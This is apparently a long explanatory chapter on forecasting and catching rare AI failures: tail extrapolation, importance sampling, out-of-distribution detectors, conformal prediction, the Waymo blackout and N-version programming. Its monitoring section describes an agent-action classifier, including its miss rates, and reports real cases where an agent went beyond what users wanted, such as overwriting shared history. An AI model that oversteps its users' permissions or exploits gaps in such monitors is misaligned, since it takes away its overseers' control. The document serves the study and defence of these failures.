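The final step extends the line to rarer prompts than the test contained. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is the point where S(ψ) equals 1/n, which is

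ψ = −(log n + b)/a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns this score back into a probability.

Suppose that the ten highest scores from 1,000 prompts lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, and the highest has a one-in-10,000 chance. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so making prompts ten times rarer raises the score by 0.41. Continuing in steps of that size gives the rest of the table.

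| Rarity of prompt | Score ψ | Chance of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

If the developer had run each of the 1,000 test prompts once, they would almost certainly have produced no failures. Yet in a deployment of a million requests, the worst prompt would fail about one time in 15. If the model answered each request once, the forecast implies about 1.3 failures in total. The rule of three, applied to 1,000 clean tests, would allow for up to 3,000 failures. The forecast is much more precise because it assumes that the line stays straight.

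### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments concerned 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit the answer. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and used the results to forecast the worst-query risk among another 10,000 to 90,000. Here, that risk is the highest probability of a particular harmful sentence in response to any single prompt.

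The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. For comparison, Jones and colleagues also tried a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most scores come from ordinary prompts, so those scores largely determine the curve's shape, and the method's estimates for the worst prompt were too low 72 per cent of the time.

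The method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for the bell curve. If the 72 per cent figure and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average (measured on the logarithmic scale). So the method usually gives a useful answer but sometimes a very bad one. Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts cut its typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 20, but hardly reduced the bell curve's.

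The bell curve did even worse at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a given failure probability. Its error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test got larger, while the straight line's error stayed around 0.8.

These prompts sought harmful information, so applying the results to benign-input failures is an inference. In an experiment closer to benign use, the researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to an assistant, for ordinary work in areas such as sales and medicine. They then gave the assistant multiple-choice questions, such as whether to carry out changes that would temporarily shut it down. The straight line's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and the bell curve's by 0.12. When no test prompt had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer most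 needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 for the straight line and 0.18 for the bell curve.

The experiments did not cover failures such as wrong drug doses or deleted files. The method might well carry over to them, since the calculation doesn't depend on what the user intended, but it does depend on the shape of the tail, which could differ between kinds of failure. The experiments also extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while a service with a billion daily requests is six orders beyond a test of 1,000.

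### A rare kind of input that the test lacks

Suppose that, in the example above, one request in 20,000 is of a kind that the model fails on half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of containing none of these. A million requests would include about 50 of them and lead to about 25 failures, compared with the 1.3 implied by the forecast. The ten highest test scores could not have reflected this risk, because they all came from other kinds of prompt. The rule of three still holds, because 25 failures is well below its upper limit of 3,000.

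*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) distinguishes three sources of error in the forecast. A missing kind of input always makes the forecast too low. Noise from fitting a line to ten points makes it slightly too high on average. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The Good–Turing estimate can show how much of future use is likely to involve unseen kinds of input, but not how badly the system will do on them.

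They tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Here p was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was typically too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast, though among Google's Gemma 3 models the factor was 5 for the version with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) and 246 for the one with 27 billion.

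Each of these forecasts used only 44 test prompts. Jones and colleagues found that accuracy improved with larger tests, so a developer with thousands of prompts would probably see smaller errors. On other measures, such as the length of a reply, the forecasts tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to the scores leveling off near a maximum while the line keeps rising. A forecast that is too high might delay a release needlessly, but it is less dangerous than one that is too low.

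### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecasting formula, because a better formula can't help if the test prompts carry no information about the rare ones. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part that stands in for the test and a large part for deployment. They fit the line to the small part, measure how badly it predicts the highest scores in the large part, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

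A model could also become more predictable by becoming uniformly bad. To discourage this, the training program ignores any adjustment that would raise a score. In a trial that lacked this safeguard and used one fixed split of the inputs, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

The method was tested in two artificial settings. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords that the model had not trained on. The typical forecast had been off by a factor of more than 50, and training reduced that to a factor of about two. In the other setting, an agent crossed a grid that rarely contained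 traps, and the squared error fell 14-fold.

Training the password model only to lower its risk cut the error by less than a factor of six. But in the grid, training the agent only to perform better improved the forecast about as much as the new method did.

This was harder to get working on the toxic WildChat prompts. In the first attempts, the models stopped giving usable replies and wrote mostly asterisks. A gentler version left the models working normally and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tested only kinds of prompt included in the training, so a developer would need to have already found the rare kinds, or at least have a collection of inputs large enough to contain them.

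A model might also learn to lower its score without behaving better. The score for the password game depended only on the first token of the reply, so a model could have revealed the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. An untrained model revealed the password in 388 of its replies, 170 of them only after the first token, while the trained model revealed it in none.

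### Making failures common on purpose

A developer can also estimate the rate of rare failures without extrapolating, by using importance sampling, which means making the failures more common in the test and then correcting for the higher rate. For example, suppose a car illegally passes one in 20 stopped school buses in staged tests, and meets a stopped school bus once every 50,000 miles in ordinary driving. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one violation per million miles. This takes a few hundred staged encounters instead of many millions of miles of driving, but it assumes that staged buses are as hard to handle as real ones.

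More generally, let p(x) be the probability of input x in real use and q(x) its probability in the special test. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

failure rate = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The two sums are equal because q(x) cancels. The second is an average over the special test, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

Suppose that one request in 100,000 to a medical assistant mentions two patients with the same surname, and the assistant mixes up their records in one of every 50 such requests. The failure rate is one in 5 million. An ordinary test of 10,000 requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of including even one such request. If the developer makes half of the 10,000 requests about patients who share a surname, the assistant will fail on about 100 of them. To correct for how much more common these requests are in the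 test than in use, each failure gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated rate is therefore 100 × 0.00002/10,000, which is again one in 5 million. With 100 failures, the estimate will typically be within about 10 per cent of the true rate.

However, the developer had to know where to look. Suppose the assistant also fails once in a million requests because of an unusual unit of measurement. The 5,000 ordinary requests in the test have only a one in 200 chance of including such a failure. The estimate would most likely stay at one in 5 million although the true rate was six times as high, and the developer could not tell from the results. If the special test excluded those inputs, even an unlimited number of runs would not correct the estimate.

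Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, automated the search for failing inputs on very small language models. The inputs were random strings of tokens, so they knew the exact probability of each one. A "failure" meant that the model picked one particular token as the next. They used 4.3 billion runs to find tokens that the model picked between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then estimated these probabilities with different methods, each limited to 65,536 runs.

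One method sampled input tokens more often if they pushed the model towards the target output. Another changed an input one token at a time, in a random walk that favoured inputs close to producing the target. Both beat ordinary sampling. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens mattered more in the larger models.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that both methods of searching for failing inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. When Parulekar and Liu compared the methods without this adjustment, the strongest existing method was one that does not search for failing inputs.

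One method for estimating the probability of a rare output records the model's activations on a sample of inputs, just before it picks a token, and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently. In practice, the method tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

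Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods of this kind, which don't require anyone to find a failing input. Its example is a catastrophe that happens only when 20 internal features are active at once, each active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if they share a cause and always occur together, it is one in 100. Assuming independence can therefore hide a serious risk, and in other cases it can exaggerate a small one.

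Importance sampling is easier to justify when the randomness is in the model's answer instead of the user's request. As Parulekar and Liu explain, Angell and colleagues used it to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They steered a copy of the model towards unsafe answers, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. Researchers can calculate both probabilities from the models, but they can't calculate the exact probability that a user will type a given request.

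Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures can be dangerous, even during an evaluation. A developer testing an agent that can delete a database would at least want to run the test on a copy of the database.

### When use differs from the test

Every calculation so far treats the test inputs, after any reweighting, as representative of real use. The rule of three can be adjusted for a limited difference between the two. If no input is more than ρ times as common in use as in the test distribution, the failure rate can be at most ρ times as high, so the bound becomes 3ρ/n. With ρ = 10 and a million tests without a failure, the bound is 30,000 failures a day for a system that handles a billion requests a day. If the test distribution entirely leaves out some kind of input that occurs in use, no finite ρ exists and the adjusted bound doesn't apply. The bound also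 fails under concept shift, because an answer that passed the test may since have become wrong.

Forecasts from near misses allow a similar correction. If inputs exceed each high score at most ρ times as often in use as in the test, a developer can use the forecast for ρn requests instead of n. In the example above, with ρ = 10, the forecast worst case for a deployment of 100,000 requests would be one in 15 instead of one in 60.

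A developer can't justify a small ρ just by showing that the two distributions look alike overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases, because a few new inputs among millions can set a new maximum. In the password game, they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The typical forecast was then wrong by a factor of about 5,000, up from more than 50. Training on samples from both distributions cut the squared error about 59-fold, but this works only if the developer can get samples of the new use in advance.

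Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under distribution shift. They suggest building the test from past queries or a small trial with real users, which would at least base it on real queries.

A developer who knows how use has changed can reuse the old results through importance sampling. If requests about patients with the same surname become ten times as common, each of the 100 failures counts ten times as much, and the estimate rises to one in 500,000 without any new runs. For changes that nobody can specify, the Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training distribution so that it covers more of what might occur. But most failures in the wider distribution may be ones that no real user would trigger, so its failure rate could be far from the rate in use.

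## Monitoring: detecting trouble and handing over to people

Once a system is in use, its developer no longer has to guess what users will send. A monitor is a program or person that watches the running system for signs of failure, so that someone can stop a harmful action or correct a wrong answer. It has to check cases one at a time, often within seconds and usually without the right answer to compare against.

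### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can check the *input* before the model processes it. On the mail-sorting machine, such a monitor might catch the new postcode format by detecting envelopes unlike any in the training data. It would not help with the invoice, which looks the same whether or not the model handles it correctly.

The model outputs its *confidence* along with its answer. Mistakes often come with low confidence, but a model that has learned to look for ink around skin lesions can be wrong and highly confident.

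With agents, a monitor can also check each *proposed action*, such as a command to delete a folder, before it runs. It then assesses whether the user would approve of that action, however unusual the request was.

*Outcomes over time* can reveal problems that no single case shows. When COVID-19 reached American hospitals, a count of sepsis alerts was enough to show that something had changed. Dietterich recommends counting near misses too, because they can expose a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses are not logged as violations. If a car must stay two metres away from pedestrians and does so only because one of them jumps aside, software would have to work out what would have happened had the pedestrian stood still to detect the near miss.

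Watching outcomes also takes time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated spacecraft landing. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect, but results for delayed readings needed careful interpretation. The strongest detector of changes in the craft's dynamics involved a trade-off with speed, which matters because an alarm is of little use after a crash.

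### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data. The simplest kind uses numbers that a classifier already produces. The classifier computes a score z_k for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

A classifier that gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0 converts them to probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The detector takes the largest probability and flags the input if it is below a threshold. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel tested images, text and speech and found that the largest probability tends to be higher for inputs a model classifies correctly than for its mistakes or for unfamiliar inputs.

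They also warned that the top class's probability is a poor measure of confidence. The exponential exaggerates differences between scores, so scores of 8, 2 and 1 give the top class 99.7 per cent. The detector can still work if wrong answers typically get 97 per cent and right ones 99.9, because it uses only the order of the probabilities.

Other detectors measure distance. Just before it scores the classes, a network summarizes the input as a list of numbers, e(x), called its features. A common method computes

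distance = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature list for class c in the training data, and Σ is a matrix that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations to the nearest class average. An input six units away scores 9 if the standard deviation is 2, and 36 if it is 1.

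Researchers are still looking for better scores. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses flatness, meaning how little a function changes near a point. On four image benchmarks, its detector was competitive on average but not the best on every dataset. Results also depend on what the unfamiliar images look like. With a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, OpenMax, an older method the paper includes for comparison, had an AUC of 0.91 when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, but 0.87 when they were photographs from the similar CIFAR-100 collection.

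In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 14 models trained on ImageNet. With thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, detectors based on the models' scores and probabilities missed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

One reason is that a network learns only the features that help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from trucks don't separate cats from dogs, and the distance method had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Dietterich describes a similar experiment with six known classes and four new ones. Training had pushed the known classes outwards from the centre of the feature space. Most images of new classes stayed near the centre, and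 others fell among the known classes.

Training on more varied data helps a model detect unfamiliar inputs. Dietterich expects that a one-wheeled electric board would still be new to a broadly trained vision model, but that the model would have the features to distinguish it from everything it was trained on. He adds that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. When Li and colleagues tested a large model trained on internet-scale data, even a detector trained on examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC.

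Developers can also add a class for "anything else", but they have to fill it with examples. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The model correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but often misclassified hamsters and mice.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues object that a low top probability shows that the model can't decide between the classes it knows, not that the input is unfamiliar. A model can also be undecided about familiar inputs, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects, each with a correct label. Probability-based detectors had an AUC of only about 0.6 when distinguishing such photographs from unfamiliar ones.

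Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to error. A model trained on handwritten digits may read typed ones correctly, and flagging them would then waste a reviewer's time. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right on 96 per cent of familiar examples. Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs missed more than 95 per cent of the examples from a different collection of sentences, which is no better than chance. But that collection uses the same three labels, so the model may have judged many of the missed examples correctly.

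The objection therefore matters more for discovering new kinds of input than for catching mistakes. If a model gives two labels similar scores, the image may be worth a second look whether or not it is familiar. Both kinds of detector miss a confident mistake on a familiar input, and they may also miss a photograph without ink.

Training a model to detect new classes better can cause mistakes on known ones. One technique, outlier exposure, trains the model to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. In experiments by Li and colleagues, it improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images of known classes, which the model should have handled.

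A developer can try to predict a model's accuracy on a whole batch of new data without knowing the right answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for doing this, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial corruption, but not for all the complex changes that occur in real data.

### Declining to answer

A system can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold and pass the case to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. The table shows a hypothetical model that reads 10,000 scans and gets 95 per cent of them right.

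| Scans the model answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100% | 500 | 5% |
| The 8,000 most confident | 80% | 80 | 1% |
| The 5,000 most confident | 50% | 10 | 0.2% |

Passing the 2,000 scans the model is least confident about to a doctor gives the doctor a chance to correct 420 errors, about one in every five scans. The next 3,000 scans contain only 70 errors, or one in 43. How many scans to pass on depends on the doctor's time and the harm a wrong reading would do.

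Abstention works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which is partly what the predictability scores for agents measured. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would be 5 per cent at every level of coverage. A threshold chosen on old data can also fail on new data. If the model misreads scans from the older machine with high confidence, it will keep giving wrong readings instead of abstaining.

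*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee about a set of answers. For each new case, the system returns every answer that is plausible enough, and the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The developer needs n examples with known answers that the model did not train on, and gives each a score:

s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right answer)

To get a guarantee of 1 − α, the developer sorts the scores and finds the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 examples and α = 0.05, that is the 950th smallest. If that score is 0.8, the system returns every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20 per cent for a new scan. If the probabilities were 70, 25 and 5 per cent, it would return the first two diagnoses and could then ask a doctor to choose between them.

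The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 999 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than the 950th score, in which case the set includes the right answer. This is true even if the model is poor, but the sets will be larger.

The 95 per cent figure is an average over all cases. If half of the sets contain a single diagnosis and all the misses are among them, then 10 per cent of the single diagnoses are wrong, although a hospital would be most inclined to trust those. The figure can also be much lower for a rare group. If scans from the older machine make up 1 per cent of the total, their sets could contain the right answer only 60 per cent of the time while the overall figure stayed at 95 per cent.

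The symmetry requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old examples and the new case is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the older machine's share grew to 20 per cent, the sets would contain the right diagnosis only 88 per cent of the time, and the method would not detect the drop. A developer who knows how much more common each kind of scan has become can restore the guarantee by weighting the old examples, much as in importance sampling. That correction doesn't work if the right answers have changed.

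### A thousand false alarms for each failure

As with input filters, even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on one input in 100,000, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Ten million inputs would include about 100 failures, of which the monitor would catch 99. It would also flag about 100,000 inputs that the system had handled correctly, or roughly 1,000 false alarms for each failure it caught.

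Only one alarm in a thousand would be real, so if a person needs a minute to check each alarm, finding one failure would take about 17 hours. A service with a billion requests a day would need more than 20,000 people, each checking alarms for eight hours a day. With so few real alarms, they would probably not stay alert.

AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. The monitor in the example would have an AUC of about 0.99, even though its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 0.1 per cent. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a measure based on precision is more informative when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

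The ratio of false alarms to real ones improves if the monitor checks only irreversible actions. Suppose that one agent action in 1,000 is irreversible and that these actions include half of all failures. Ten million actions would then include 10,000 irreversible ones, 50 of them failures. The same monitor would catch 49 or 50 of these failures and raise about 100 false alarms, or two for each real one. The monitor's accuracy is unchanged, but failures now make up one in 200 of the actions it checks.

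The other 50 failures would go unchecked, and somebody would have to notice and reverse them. The developer also has to know in advance which actions are irreversible. Deleting a database is an obvious candidate, but sending an email with the wrong attachment is easier to overlook.

### Checking an agent's actions

Anthropic uses a similar division in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a monitor. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because users can review the edits in the project's stored versions. This would not have helped with the Git project that had no stored versions. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder go to a classifier, which is a language model.

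The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a dangerous command. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags a command, a slower stage reasons about the same input before deciding.

Anthropic tested this in March 2026 on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4 per cent, but misses rose to 17 per cent.

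With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

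If one checked action in 10,000 were overeager, these rates would imply about 48 false alarms for each action caught. That would be tiresome for a person, but it is much more tolerable when the monitor first sends the refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

The monitor did far worse in a test of ambiguous permissions, where an action the user had allowed was always close to one the user had not allowed. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, it missed 81 per cent of the unauthorized actions and blocked 20 per cent of the authorized ones. The counts in the summary imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets actions of their kind through unchecked. Real sessions contain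 fewer such cases, so 81 per cent is not an estimate of the usual miss rate. The test does show how much the result depends on the choice of cases, and that exempting low-risk actions from checks lets some unauthorized ones through.

People are not necessarily a better safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. The testers caught only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, so adding their review would have helped very little. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, since users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic still recommends that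 users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may first send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, then wait for the reply.

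Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator more detail in January. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had few problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual level. The company suspended the service at 5.55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo noted that not all of these stops happened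 at dark signals.

Emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that they made 31 calls to the company's hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped taking passengers, because suspending the service did not clear the cars already in the road.

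At a hearing in March, Waymo apologized and said the surge in requests had delayed both its remote workers and its hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The authority reported that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but that figure appears to be the number of stops.

Critics mostly blamed planning. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued that the event was foreseeable. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Some experts suspected that the cars had lost their phone connection, but Waymo blames the backlog.

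### Human backup and simultaneous requests

A company can serve many cars with a few remote workers as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every four hours and each request takes a minute to answer. That makes 200 requests an hour, which keeps three or four people busy. If the requests are independent, the cars would need more than ten people at once less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

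Now suppose the lights go out and each car sends a question after every 12 minutes of driving. At first, 67 questions arrive each minute, and ten people can answer only ten of them. Within five minutes, more than 200 cars are waiting. The queue eventually stops growing, but only because waiting cars send no new questions. By then about 680 of the 800 cars are stopped, and each waits more than an hour for an answer. Answering promptly would take more than 60 people, who would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

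These numbers are invented, but Waymo's staffing also depends on cars needing help at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles.

Poor management of the queue can make such delays worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. Clearing them would mean answering certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's software treats each car as independent. Waiting for advice may be safe for one uncertain car, but much less so when dozens wait on the same streets.

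Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer of them. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which lets staff act sooner. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Cummings went further, calling for additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. San Francisco likewise asked for emergency plans that scale with the number of cars.

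California adopted new rules in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The rules also set standards for remote staff, including training.

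Fewer confirmation requests mean shorter queues but also fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. How much those chances matter depends on how good people's answers are. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Every company in a Senate inquiry said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office found that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim.

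The changes did not end the traffic jams. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the holiday and its fireworks. The mayor wrote that the manual controls for emergency workers had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Before the storm on 18 November, Waymo reduced the number of cars on the road as a precaution, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several still got stuck in the floods, but a smaller fleet limits how many cars can need help at once.

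## Redundancy: when a second system helps

Waymo's human backup failed in San Francisco because a blackout caused many cars to request help at once. A second machine can respond faster than a person, but it may fail when the first does. The benefit of redundancy depends mostly on how often the two systems fail together.

### The promise of a majority vote

Suppose three systems answer the same question, and the user gets whatever answer at least two of them give. Each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the vote fails if two or more are wrong. There are three ways to pick exactly two wrong systems, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. So

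probability that the vote fails = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three systems each fail once in 100 tries, and fail independently, their majority vote fails about three times in 10,000, or about 34 times less often. But if each system is wrong more than half the time, voting raises the error rate, for example from 60 per cent to 65 per cent.

Multiplying the systems' failure probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate components fail for the same reason. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

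Let β be the share of each system's failures that hit all three at once, and let the rest be independent. For small p,

probability that the vote fails ≈ βp + 3(1 − β)²p²

With p = 0.01 and β = 5 per cent, the common failures contribute 0.0005 and the independent ones about 0.00027. One failure in 20 is common to all three systems, yet such failures cause about two-thirds of the wrong votes. They matter even more when the individual systems are better:

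| Failure rate of one system | Improvement if all failures are independent | Improvement if 5% are common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34-fold | 13-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 334-fold | 19-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,334-fold | 20-fold |

The improvement can't exceed 1/β, which is 20 here, however reliable the three systems are. A developer who wants a larger improvement has to reduce the failures the systems share.

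### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Three copies of a mechanical part rarely wear out at the same moment, so engineers can often treat such failures as independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that engineers can't assume the same about design faults in software. Identical copies of a program contain the same faults, so in *N-version programming* separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs.

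Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether a hypothetical anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

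The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. To find how many joint failures independence predicts, let p_i be the failure rate of program i. The chance P₀ that no program fails on an input is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). If P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, then

expected joint failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates this to be about 127. Two or more programs actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those.

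Some of the joint failures came from shared misunderstandings. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. The shared mistakes were made by students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

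Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three using a majority vote failed on about 40. But if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the group would have failed on about one per million.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the two computer scientists who had proposed N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's programming process was casual, its task small and its testing inadequate. They said a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before acceptance testing.

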